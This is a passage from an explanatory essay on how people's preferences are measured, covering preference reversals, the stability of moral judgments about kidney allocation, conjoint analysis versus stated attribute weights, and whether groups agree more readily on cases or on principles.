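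Reversals also occur in choices that don't involve gambles. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Both groups were judging a concrete case, but their answers would have led an analyst to recommend different programmes.

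### Judging options together and apart

Judgments can also reverse depending on whether people see the options side by side. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Some people saw both dictionaries, and others saw only one:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
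| Condition | like new | torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average price, seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average price, seen together | $19 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When people see the dictionaries together, they can compare the number of entries, which then matters more to them than the cover.

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2002), Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov reported similar reversals among mock jurors. In one case, a child suffered burns because a manufacturer's pyjamas were not fire-resistant enough. In another, a bank's dishonest dealings cost a second bank $10 million. When jurors considered one case at a time, they awarded more in punitive damages to the bank than to the child. When they considered both together, they raised the child's award above the bank's. Jurors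 who see only the fraud probably start from the $10 million and compare the case with other frauds, and don't compare it with a child's burns until they see both cases.

Real jurors normally see only one case. Legislators have a similar problem when they set penalties one law at a time. The paper points out that American law allowed a larger fine for violating the Wild Bird Conservation Act than for a serious breach of workplace safety rules. A general principle, such as that physical injuries should carry larger penalties than financial harm, would have prompted the jurors to compare the two kinds of case.

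People may sometimes do better to judge options separately, because a separate judgment may be closer to what they will experience. For example, a tenant who views two flats on the same morning may pay £50 a month more for a slightly larger kitchen, then live there for three years without another kitchen to compare it with.

### Whether experience settles preferences

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the work on preference reversals, listing thirteen possible flaws in it. They paid participants according to their answers and let them say they were indifferent, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes, which did not eliminate the reversals either.

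Plott later proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them, so their early answers to an unfamiliar question are a poor guide to what they prefer. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis, and there is some evidence for it. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made repeated decisions, saw the results and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency.

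Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, found that people became more consistent without such penalties. They paid 84 students to listen to annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. After practicing, each student chose between pairs of noises 45 times, heard the chosen noise each time, and then rated all ten noises. Among students who had practiced by reading descriptions and hearing the noises, the share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine.

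Practice didn't always give people an accurate idea of how consistent they were. Some students had practised on easy choices, where two noises were equally loud and long but listening to one paid more, and others had practised on hard choices with trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard practice produced steadier preferences, although the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups. Yet the students who had practised on easy choices were more confident.

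People can become more consistent without discovering a preference they already had. A trader who loses money through inconsistent prices has a reason to make them consistent, whatever prices they started with. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec also used annoying noises, but first asked people whether they would listen again for a particular sum, such as 10 cents or 50 cents. People asked about the larger sum then demanded more money across a series of noises. Everyone asked for more to hear longer noises, so each person's prices looked consistent even though their overall level depended on the arbitrary sum in the first question.

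More recent evidence comes from choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people whose job was to compare AI responses did not notice when their stated preferences were swapped. This fits the view that they had constructed their preferences on the spot, but they may instead have been inattentive or cared little about the difference between the responses.

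Even if Plott is right, few people get the practice his hypothesis requires. Someone might rent six flats in a lifetime and face no market penalty for valuing quiet differently each time.

### Who should get the kidney?

Moral judgments might be steadier, since people often hold moral views firmly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, they analysed answers from 52 people, who judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise them. Here are two of those pairs:

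| | Easy pair, patient A | Easy pair, patient B | Hard pair, patient A | Hard pair, patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |
| Share of all answers | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

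The researchers measured stability as the share of occasions on which a person chose whichever patient they chose more often. It averaged 99% or more for the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% for the three hard ones. The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who tossed a coin on twenty occasions would score about 59% on average, so the second range is less impressive than it sounds. A person with a stability of 86% would give different answers on two occasions about a quarter of the time.

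Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when the two patients scored close together, using weights inferred from each person's own choices. Switching between two options that someone values almost equally is not much of a mistake. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since for each hard pair people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain them either, since the patients in both pairs above differ on all five features.

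The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. On average, models of two sessions from the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, but the researchers fitted those to all of each person's sessions, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. To find out how much disagreement came from the method, they repeated the analysis with simulated answers that followed a fixed set of rules perfectly, and the simulated sessions agreed on 89%. A person's judgments in one session are therefore a rather imperfect guide to their judgments in another, but the method accounts for around half of the disagreement.

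In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a much larger group, of whom 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Those with the steadiest answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature.

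Keswani and colleagues point out that a person who uses fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired. In the first case we should trust their later answers, and in the second their earlier ones. We can't tell which from the choices alone, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. This means collecting general statements again, at least as a supplement.

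People also change their answers in other moral cases and in expert work. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts scored a set of proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by at most one point. The experts' opinions may have been more stable than their scores, since a small change of opinion can change a score from 3 to 4. The paper's percentages are also all multiples of an eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

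### Thinking abstractly about concrete products

If people's judgments of cases are inconsistent because they get caught up in details, thinking more abstractly might help. One experiment tested this with 158 business students, who rated the same laptop, phone, camera, tablet and e-reader on a scale from 1 to 15 in two sessions two weeks apart. Before each set of ratings, some students did an exercise about why people do things, meant to make them think abstractly. Others did one about how people do things, meant to make them think concretely.

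| First session | Second session | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Abstract | 2.01 |
| Concrete | Concrete | 2.71 |
| Abstract | Concrete | 2.75 |
| Concrete | Abstract | 2.86 |

Students who thought abstractly both times gave the most consistent ratings, although earlier studies had conflicting results. The advantage was only about 0.7 points on a 15-point scale, and it may be partly an artefact. If abstract thinking leads people to give everything a middling rating, their ratings will change less even if they are no surer of what they like.

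The experiment suggests that people may judge cases more steadily when they keep their general aims in mind. The pattern did not hold for the e-reader, the product the students knew least about. The researchers suggest that people unfamiliar with a product have too little general knowledge to base an abstract judgment on. The experiment doesn't show that general preference statements are steadier than case judgments, because all the students were judging particular products.

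## Which method better predicts what people go on to choose?

Consistent ratings of laptops are of little use to a manufacturer unless they help predict which laptop people will buy. Researchers collect both general statements of preference and judgments of specific cases, then test which better predicts further choices. In most of these comparisons, stated weights have predicted about as well as weights inferred from cases, and in a few they have predicted better.

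### How analysts turn answers into forecasts

In a review of ways to find attribute weights, John and Edwards (1978) called stating them direct estimation and inferring them indirect estimation. Market researchers usually take the indirect route, through *conjoint analysis*. The analyst describes a product by a few attributes, gives each attribute a few levels, and asks people to judge complete descriptions, called profiles. The analyst then calculates how much each level added to the judgments, which is its part-worth. Suppose someone rates these four flats:

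| Rent | Commute | Noise | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 20 minutes | quiet | 85 |
| £1,000 | 40 minutes | noisy | 40 |
| £1,200 | 20 minutes | noisy | 35 |
| £1,200 | 40 minutes | quiet | 60 |

Each rent appears once with each commute and once with each noise level, so the effects don't get mixed up. The cheaper flats average 62.5 and the more expensive ones 47.5, so the lower rent is worth 15 points. Likewise, the shorter commute is worth 10 points and quiet is worth 35. The analyst can now forecast ratings for flats that the person hasn't judged. A quiet flat at £1,000 with a 40-minute commute should score 75, which is 10 points less than the first flat.

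Early conjoint studies used ratings like these. As *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) recounts, researchers later moved to asking people to choose between profiles, which is closer to what buyers do. The analyst can no longer take simple averages and instead needs a model of how values lead to choices. A common one is:

P(choose A over B) = exp(V_A) ÷ (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

Here V is the sum of an option's part-worths. If A's total is higher by 1, the person should choose A about 73% of the time. The analyst finds the part-worths that make the person's actual choices most probable.

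In a *self-explicated method*, people rate a product's attributes separately and never judge the whole product. They rate how desirable each level of an attribute is, from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best. They then rate how important the difference between the worst and best levels of each attribute is, and the analyst rescales these ratings to add up to 100. The part-worth of a level is its attribute's importance multiplied by the level's desirability and divided by 10. If the commute has an importance of 30 and a person rates 35 minutes at 5, that commute adds 15 points to a flat's total.

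### Whole ratings and ratings in parts

Decision analysts call a person's overall verdict on an option a holistic judgment. A decomposed judgment is a score the analyst calculates from the person's separate answers about the option's attributes. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, gave two reasons to expect decomposed judgments to be better. People can keep only a handful of considerations in mind at once, so they tend to ignore some attributes when they judge a whole option. Their holistic judgments also contain more random error as the number of attributes grows.

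In Fischer's first experiment, five students judged hypothetical compact cars, 12 described by three attributes and 18 described by nine, such as fuel economy, braking distance and comfort. Each student judged every car in three ways: on a scale from 0 to 100, by how many dollars more or less it was worth than an average car, and through a gamble. The gamble offered some chance of getting the best possible car and otherwise gave the worst, and the student named the chance that would make them indifferent between gambling and taking the car being judged. Afterwards, the students built a decomposed version of each measure from separate answers about the attributes.

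If the three measures capture the same preferences, they should give similar scores. Fischer put all the scores on a common scale from 0 to 100 and calculated the average gap between them. These are the median gaps for the cars with nine attributes:

| Measures compared | Gap between holistic scores | Gap between decomposed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and dollar value | 9 | 6 |
| Rating and gamble | 15 | 6 |
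| Dollar value and gamble | 15 | 9 |

The decomposed scores depended less on the type of question than the holistic judgments did, but they didn't rank the cars any more consistently overall. The students made all their holistic judgments first, so practice may have helped the decomposed ones. The sample was also very small, with only five students.

The second experiment used ten students and 27 hypothetical job offers, which covered every combination of three salaries, three cities and three types of work. Each student's decomposed scores differed from their holistic ratings by a median of 7 points out of 100. When students rated some of the same jobs holistically a second time, their two ratings differed by 6 points on average. The decomposed scores were therefore almost as close to a holistic rating as the student's own second rating was, so the choice of method would matter very little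 to an analyst for options this simple.

Even when the methods closely match, showing which is better requires a further standard, such as the return on an investment. Fischer found only two earlier experiments that had used such a standard, and in both, decomposed judgments did slightly better than holistic ones.

### Why decomposition can reduce noise

Decomposition can reduce noise in the same way as averaging several judgments, except that the judgments are about different attributes. Suppose a person rates k attributes that count equally. Each rating is a true score tᵢ plus a random error eᵢ with variance σ², and the errors are independent. The analyst takes the average:

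score = (1/k) × Σ (tᵢ + eᵢ)

The variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which gives:

error variance = kσ² ÷ k² = σ² ÷ k

The typical error is the square root of this, σ ÷ √k. If σ is 10 points, the typical error is about 5.8 with three attributes, 4.5 with five and 2.9 with twelve, and each added attribute reduces it by less than the one before.

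The comparison with a holistic rating assumes that people rate a single attribute with as much error as a whole flat. They may rate single attributes more accurately, since the length of a commute is easier to judge than the merits of a home. Unequal weights reduce the benefit, because the error variance becomes σ² × Σwᵢ². With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an error of 10 points falls only to 6.2.

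Correlated errors, such as those caused by a good mood, reduce the benefit of averaging much more. When every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error variance is σ² × (1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, averaging over three attributes reduces an error of 10 points only to 8.2, and adding more attributes can't reduce it below 7.1.

The formula also leaves out some errors that averaging cannot remove. The person may state the wrong weights, forget an attribute, or have preferences that don't add up across attributes in the way the analyst assumes.

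Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, tested the prediction about noise by asking people to repeat their answers. One group judged options with three attributes and another judged options with five. In both groups, decomposed scores had significantly less random error than holistic ones. The error did not differ significantly between the groups, but the formula predicts only a modest reduction with five attributes, from 5.8 to 4.5 in the example.

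*Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* (1992) describes a similar experiment with six hypothetical jobs. People evaluated the jobs at four levels of detail, from one overall rating to ratings of twelve specific attributes, and again two weeks later. Their scores changed less between the sessions when they evaluated the jobs in more detail. But the correlation between the sessions did not improve significantly, so people may not have ranked the jobs any more consistently.

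One possible explanation is that averaging many attributes pushes all the scores towards the middle. Most jobs have some good features and some bad ones, so a twelve-part score might put all six jobs between 50 and 65. The scores then can't change as much, but the jobs can change rank just as easily. This matters because people choosing a job need to know which one ranks first.

Decomposition has this advantage only over a single holistic judgment, because a regression on fifteen holistic ratings also averages out errors. Each weight in the regression depends on many ratings. To find out whether people's statements or their case judgments are more informative, we have to compare stated weights with weights inferred from many cases.

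### Choosing college applicants

Schoemaker and Waid made that comparison in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*. They asked 70 people to evaluate hypothetical college applicants who differed in two test scores, school grades and extracurricular activities. Everyone used all five methods:

| Method | What people did |
|---|---|
| Regression | Gave overall evaluations of ten and fifteen applicants |
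| Direct trade-offs | Said how much of one attribute they would give up for another |
| Repeated comparison of attributes | Compared the importance of attributes two at a time, with more comparisons than strictly necessary |
| Points | Divided 100 points among the attributes |
| Equal weights | Nothing: the analyst put the attributes on a common scale and weighted them equally |

Each person then compared twenty more pairs of applicants and said which they preferred and how strongly. The methods produced systematically different weights, but on average they predicted these comparisons about equally well. Only equal weights did clearly worse. Dividing 100 points, which takes perhaps a minute, did about as well as fitting a model to fifteen evaluations.

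The methods could give different weights and still predict equally well because forecasts of this kind often depend little on the exact weights. If applicants with good grades also tend to have good test scores, most sensible weights will rank them in much the same order. Fischer describes research in which experts disagreed about weights, yet the resulting scores were very similar. Schoemaker and Waid's result is therefore stronger evidence that people know their own weights well enough for this task than that they know them accurately. The weights still had to be roughly right, since equal weights predicted less well.

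In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) asked people to evaluate colleges holistically and attribute by attribute, and to compare them in pairs. The combined attribute ratings matched the paired comparisons better than the holistic ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. The advantage of rating attributes separately may therefore depend on the number of options.

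In all three of their studies, participants preferred giving holistic ratings, even though these did worse statistically. The third study, about job applicants, tested whether people like holistic ratings because they can more easily include considerations that appeal to them but shouldn't count. The results suggested that separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant attributes. An interviewer who has to score qualifications separately will find it harder to favor an applicant for something irrelevant, such as which football team they support.

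Schoemaker and Waid's participants had less trust in the methods they found harder, although the methods predicted about equally well. People may therefore trust a method for reasons unrelated to how well it predicts.

### Predicting jobs and purchases

In *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2007) report that researchers who tested conjoint analysis against self-explicated methods frequently did not find it superior. Leigh, MacKay and Summers compared the reliability and validity of the two in 1984, when many people assumed that conjoint analysis was more valid because it made respondents face trade-offs. Sattler and Hensel-Börner cite an estimate of about 400 commercial conjoint studies a year in the early 1980s and suggest that the number probably passed 1,000 in the 1990s. Self-explicated methods are quicker and cheaper, so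 companies that used conjoint analysis may have paid more without getting better forecasts.

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from real job choices. In a study published in 1988, Srinivasan used MBA students' stated preferences to predict which jobs they would take a few months later. He first removed any job with a feature the student had called unacceptable, however good the job was otherwise, then scored the rest by adding up their part-worths, the values the student placed on each feature. His predictions were slightly more accurate than those of an earlier study that had used trade-off questions to forecast the same kind of choice. The difference was small and came from comparing two separate studies, so it doesn't show that stated preferences are superior, only that they can forecast an important decision months in advance about as well as a more elaborate method.

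Removing unacceptable options can improve predictions a good deal. Adding up scores for each feature allows a low rent to make up for almost anything, but a tenant who uses a wheelchair won't take a fourth-floor flat without a lift at any price. Asking one question can reveal a limit that a set of choices never tests, as with the rule about the flood plain.

Srinivasan and Park tried combining the methods in 1997. They asked people for their stated preferences, found the attributes that mattered most to each person, and ran a conjoint study on those attributes alone. The stated preferences alone predicted people's choices slightly better than the combination did, although the difference was not statistically significant.

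Researchers have also checked self-explicated forecasts against sales. They took pairs of products sold at about the same time with similar marketing support, and compared each pair's sales ratio with the ratio that people's answers implied. Four such tests supported the method. Sales are a much better standard than answers to another survey, but these tests don't show that the method works better than conjoint analysis.

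### Asking for trade-offs between attributes

A well-known weakness of self-explicated methods is that people can easily say everything is important. Asking them to divide 100 points among the attributes prevents this, but few people can do so sensibly with a dozen attributes. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, tried to solve both problems by asking people to rank the attributes and then trade them off two at a time.

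In their method, a person first rates the levels of each attribute and ranks the attributes by how valuable an improvement from the worst level to the best would be. The computer then shows two of these improvements, such as a camera with 5 megapixels instead of 2 and a battery that lasts 600 pictures instead of 150. The person divides 100 points between them. A split of 75 to 25 means the first improvement is worth three times as much as the second.

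The computer chooses each question according to the earlier answers. One person ranked resolution first, battery life sixth and video clips last. After three questions, the computer estimated the importance of these attributes at 21.4, 8.5 and 0.7, and filled in the others by assuming even steps between them. It then worked out where this assumption could be most wrong, by multiplying the gap between two known attributes by the number of attributes between them and halving the result:

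- resolution to battery life: 12.88 × 4 ÷ 2 = 25.8
- battery life to video clips: 7.78 × 5 ÷ 2 = 19.5

The next questions were about price because it was in the middle of the upper group. Finally, a regression on the logarithms of the ratios combined all the answers into one set of weights.

Netzer and Srinivasan tested this on cameras with 12 attributes, using about 150 participants, and on laptops with 14, using about 190. They randomly assigned participants to different methods, then used the answers to predict which of four products each person ranked first. Two of the rival methods, adaptive conjoint analysis and the fast polyhedral method, started with ordinary self-explicated questions and added comparisons between partly described products. These two methods differed in how the computer chose the comparisons.

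| Method | Cameras: first choice correct | Laptops: first choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive trade-offs between attributes | 61% | 54% |
| Ordinary self-explicated ratings | 45% | – |
| Fast polyhedral method | 44% | – |
| Adaptive conjoint analysis | 40% | 46% |
| Fixed set of trade-offs, without ranking | – | 46% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

In the camera study, participants in the two rival groups made 21 comparisons between products. Adding these to their stated weights did not improve the predictions, and the hit rate fell slightly, though not significantly. Asking about general preferences through a ranking and trade-off questions helped far more, and Netzer and Srinivasan attribute about half of the improvement to each. Predictions based on five to seven trade-off questions were about as accurate as those based on the full set.

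The participants who traded off attributes gave much more unequal weights than those who rated importance. This may partly explain the better predictions, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the other methods did significantly worse even after the researchers stretched their weights to the spread that predicted best. The ranking and trade-offs must also have shown more accurately which attributes mattered most to each person.

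Other research suggests that the wording of questions about weights matters. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, 200 people stated weights in four ways for choosing a nuclear waste site. Swing weighting and judging ratios of importance gave fairly consistent answers, but the researchers doubted the answers' external validity (how well they fit evidence from outside the method). They recommended asking people about trade-offs, with an analyst helping them correct inconsistencies, and also asking how much money each improvement is worth.

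There are several reasons to doubt that the camera results count against case judgments in general. The rival methods were hybrids that already relied on stated weights. Their comparisons described products on only two or three attributes, so nobody judged a complete camera. The software for the fast polyhedral method made people wait six to eight seconds between questions, which may have made them less careful. Srinivasan, who had helped to develop self-explicated methods, also helped to produce much of the evidence in their favour. And when the researchers used a statistical method that pools information across people, the lead over adaptive conjoint analysis in the laptop study fell from 8 percentage points to 4, which was no longer significant.

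Conjoint analysis has improved since then. *ConjointNet* (2025) presents a neural network that finds interactions between attributes in people's choices. The network predicted significantly better than traditional conjoint analysis on two public datasets, so older comparisons may underestimate how much information case judgments contain. In *Measuring latent individual difference variables with a conjoint design*, Weijters, Deltomme and colleagues propose using ratings of product profiles instead of the usual questionnaires to measure how much people value something, such as sustainability. Neither paper directly answers the older question. Answering it would require comparing how well a modern choice-based model and carefully elicited trade-offs predict the same people's real purchases.

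### Predicting another questionnaire

Most of these studies test predictions against further judgments of hypothetical cases. Schoemaker and Waid used twenty more pairs of applicants, and Netzer and Srinivasan used rankings of cameras that nobody had to buy. This could favour methods based on cases, because people may make the same mistakes in the test as in the judgments used to build the model. If someone gives too much weight to the brand name whenever they look at a product profile, a model of those judgments will include that mistake and so predict the next judgment correctly. Stated weights that reflect what the person cares about will seem less accurate.

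The performance of stated weights is therefore notable. But hypothetical choices may also favour stated weights, because they usually present each product as a list of attributes. Stated likings may predict best when people only read about the options, as with the dating websites in the babyfacedness studies. Reading a list of camera specifications is much closer to reading about a website than to sampling it, so stated weights might predict less well if people could handle the cameras first.

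Using the same list of attributes throughout also makes both methods look better than they are. In the camera study, the researchers described every camera only by 12 attributes that people in a pretest had called important. Features outside that list, such as how a camera feels to hold, could not lower anyone's hit rate, although they would affect sales. The problem is larger when analysts rely on people's own lists, because people forget around half of their objectives.

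People's inconsistency also limits the hit rates. If people ranked the same four cameras twice and put the same one first only 75% of the time, a method that predicted 61% of first choices would be doing quite well. Fischer's second experiment is useful partly because he measured this limit.

An accurate forecast of people's choices may not be good advice, since it includes their biases. Srinivasan's job study comes closer than most to testing what people wanted after serious thought, but it still compared predictions with the jobs people took, not with whether they were glad they took them.

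### When each method does better

An analyst who can get only one judgment of each option should usually ask people to judge its attributes separately, provided that the list of attributes is reasonably complete. When people can judge many options as wholes, weights inferred from those judgments predict choices about as well, and they predict better when attributes interact or when people can't name what they are responding to. For example, a perfumer would learn more from someone's reactions to thirty scents than from their opinions about bergamot.

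Stated preferences are more useful when products have a dozen or more attributes, because people can't take in that many at once and an analyst would need many profiles to separate the attributes' effects. Stated preferences also capture firm limits better. The analyst should ask people to trade off specific improvements, because a simple rating of importance misses much of what they know.

A letting agent with four hundred flats should begin by asking what the tenant would refuse and how much extra rent they would pay for a shorter commute. Once the tenant has viewed the best three flats, their reactions will probably predict their choice better than their earlier answers.

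## Do people agree more about cases or about principles?

People can agree on a case without agreeing on what matters. Three friends who want to share a flat might all choose the same one, one because it is quiet, one because of the commute and one because it gets the sun. Three other friends might agree that they want "somewhere nice that isn't too expensive", then argue about every flat they see. Which kind of agreement is easier to reach matters when a group has to decide together, and researchers have reported strong evidence for both.

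### A commission that agreed on its recommendations

The best-known example of agreement on cases comes from medical ethics. In 1974, after well-publicised abuses in medical experiments, the US Congress set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to recommend rules for research on groups such as children and prisoners. Its eleven members included scientists, lawyers and theologians. Albert Jonsen, a member, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, an adviser, report in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that the members usually agreed on what to recommend but gave different principles as their reasons.

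Jonsen and Toulmin took this as support for casuistry, a method of moral reasoning that starts from clear cases and compares doubtful ones with them. According to Luna's *Reflexiones sobre los casos y la casuística en bioética*, it had been out of favour since Pascal attacked it in the seventeenth century. A commissioner might ask whether a proposed experiment on children is more like weighing them or giving them a disease. People can make that comparison whether they think cruelty is wrong because God forbids it or only because of the suffering.

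But the members also agreed on three principles, which they named in their Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. *Public Moral Discourse* describes the Commission's recommendations as resting on these principles. The philosopher Beauchamp, who helped to draft the report, links respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to weighing risks against benefits, and justice to fair selection of subjects. He claims only that principles support more particular judgments, not that anyone could deduce the right verdict from them. So the members must have disagreed about something deeper than these three principles, or about what the principles meant.

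### Agreements that leave out the theory

Sunstein (1995) similarly argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that judges try to agree on a result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling the larger question. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

Suppose three judges hear the case of a landlord who kept a tenant's deposit because the carpet was worn. One believes courts should protect the weaker party, another that they should enforce contracts as written, and the third that they should encourage landlords to maintain their property. All three can order the landlord to return the deposit on the ground that deposits don't cover ordinary wear. Sunstein thinks such agreements help keep a society stable and let people with different commitments show each other respect.

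The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends. Sunstein begins his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* with that passage. A secondary end, such as keeping promises, is still fairly general, so people may find it easiest to agree somewhere between a grand theory and a single case.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also describes people who agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", but disagree about what it requires. He considers this kind of agreement crucial to making a constitution, and agreement on particular practices crucial to living under one.

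When people agree on a case without agreeing on a theory, their agreement may not extend to the next case. The friends who chose flat B for its quiet, commute and sun will disagree if the landlord withdraws it and the next flat is quiet, dark and remote. Decisions made one at a time can also be inconsistent with each other, as the mock jurors' awards to the burned child and the defrauded bank were.

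### Near-unanimity on democracy, but not on its applications

Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, found that people agreed on principles but disagreed on their applications. Many political theorists had written that a democracy needs widespread agreement on its basic principles. To test this, Prothro and Grigg surveyed a random 1% of the registered voters in two university towns: Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They expected agreement to be more likely there because both towns had unusually many educated voters.

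Between 94.7% and 98.0% of the voters agreed with each of five general statements: that democracy is the best form of government, that officials should be chosen by majority vote, that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, that people in the minority should be free to criticise decisions, and that they should be free to try to win a majority.

Voters also heard ten more specific statements. Prothro and Grigg classed one answer to each as "democratic" because they thought it followed from the general principles. In the table, "split" means that between 25% and 75% gave that answer:

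| Specific statement, shortened | Ann Arbor | Tallahassee |
|---|---|---|
| Only the well-informed should vote in a city referendum | Split, leaning democratic | Split, leaning undemocratic |
| Only taxpayers should vote on tax-funded projects | Over 75% undemocratic | Over 75% undemocratic |
| White people should stop an elected Black mayor taking office | Over 75% democratic | Split, leaning democratic |
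| People should stop an elected Communist mayor taking office | Split, leaning undemocratic | Split, leaning undemocratic |
| A doctors' association may get doctors to vote as a bloc | Split, leaning undemocratic | Split, leaning undemocratic |
| Someone may give a speech against religion | Split, leaning democratic | Split, leaning democratic |
| Someone may give a speech for nationalising big industries | Over 75% democratic | Over 75% democratic |
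| A Communist may give a speech for Communism | Split, leaning democratic | Split, leaning undemocratic |
| A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | Over 75% democratic | Split, leaning democratic |
| A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | Split, leaning undemocratic | Split, leaning undemocratic |

Agreement did not reach 90% on any of the ten statements. Highly educated voters gave more democratic answers, but even they reached 90% agreement on only three in Ann Arbor and none in Tallahassee.

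Many voters must have endorsed a principle but rejected its application. At least 94.7% agreed that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, yet more than 75% would have let only taxpayers vote on tax-funded projects. At least 94.7 + 75 − 100, or about 70%, of voters must therefore have held both views.

Prothro and Grigg regard this as plainly inconsistent if the principle has no exceptions. But people seldom mean their principles so strictly. For example, hardly anyone who wants every citizen to have an equal chance would let a six-year-old citizen vote. Some of the voters may have had other exceptions in mind.

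The wording may also have exaggerated the contrast. The democratic answer was to agree with all five general statements but to disagree with six of the ten specific ones. Voters inclined to agree with whatever an interviewer read out would therefore have seemed more democratic on the general statements than on the specific ones. This can't explain the whole contrast, since voters also split on the statements about religion, Communist speeches and the doctors' association, where agreeing was the democratic answer.

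Even the specific statements are rules about types of cases. In Tallahassee, 42.0% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. A few months earlier, a Black candidate had campaigned for the office, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct him. Prothro and Grigg suggest that many people with undemocratic opinions are too apathetic to act on them, but some respondents may also have felt differently about an actual candidate.

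### Less spending overall, but more on most things

Attitudes to public spending show a similar contrast. In *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967), Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril classed about half of Americans as conservative on general questions about government, but about two-thirds as liberal on particular programmes. Later American surveys have repeatedly found people who want the government to spend less overall but more on most of the programmes the interviewer names.

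This sounds like a contradiction, but a survey can produce the pattern even if everyone is consistent. Suppose three voters want these changes in spending, in billions of dollars:

| | Schools | Health | Roads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Voter 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Voter 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

For each programme, two of the three people want more spending, but all three want less spending overall. Percentages for separate questions therefore don't show how many individuals contradict themselves. The calculation for Prothro and Grigg's voters works only because both majorities were so large.

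A person may also want cuts in something the survey leaves out, such as interest on the national debt, or may think about taxes only when asked about total spending. But no budget can satisfy someone who wants more spending on everything and a smaller total. Asking them to divide a fixed sum would reveal this conflict better than asking about the programmes one at a time.

### Why the findings point in opposite directions

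People agree easily on vague principles because these rule out so little. Almost any voter can support free speech while assuming that it doesn't cover speech they find intolerable. Disagreement appears only when people have to say what they would exclude. If Prothro and Grigg had asked whether free speech should outweigh public safety, they would probably have found much less agreement.

Agreement on cases depends just as much on which cases people judge. In the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, nearly all the answers to one easy pair favoured the same patient, while answers to a hard pair divided almost evenly. A researcher could show that people agree about cases, or that they disagree, by choosing suitable pairs. Prothro and Grigg asked about race and Communism in the United States of the 1950s, when both were bitterly divisive. There is no obvious way to draw a fair sample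 of all principles and all cases, so comparing percentages alone can't settle which produces more agreement.

The commissioners and the voters were also in very different situations. The commissioners spent several years together, heard the same evidence and could reword a recommendation until most of them could sign it. The voters each responded alone to statements they could not change. A commissioner may have supported a recommendation partly because the others were persuasive, or because he or she wanted to finish the report.

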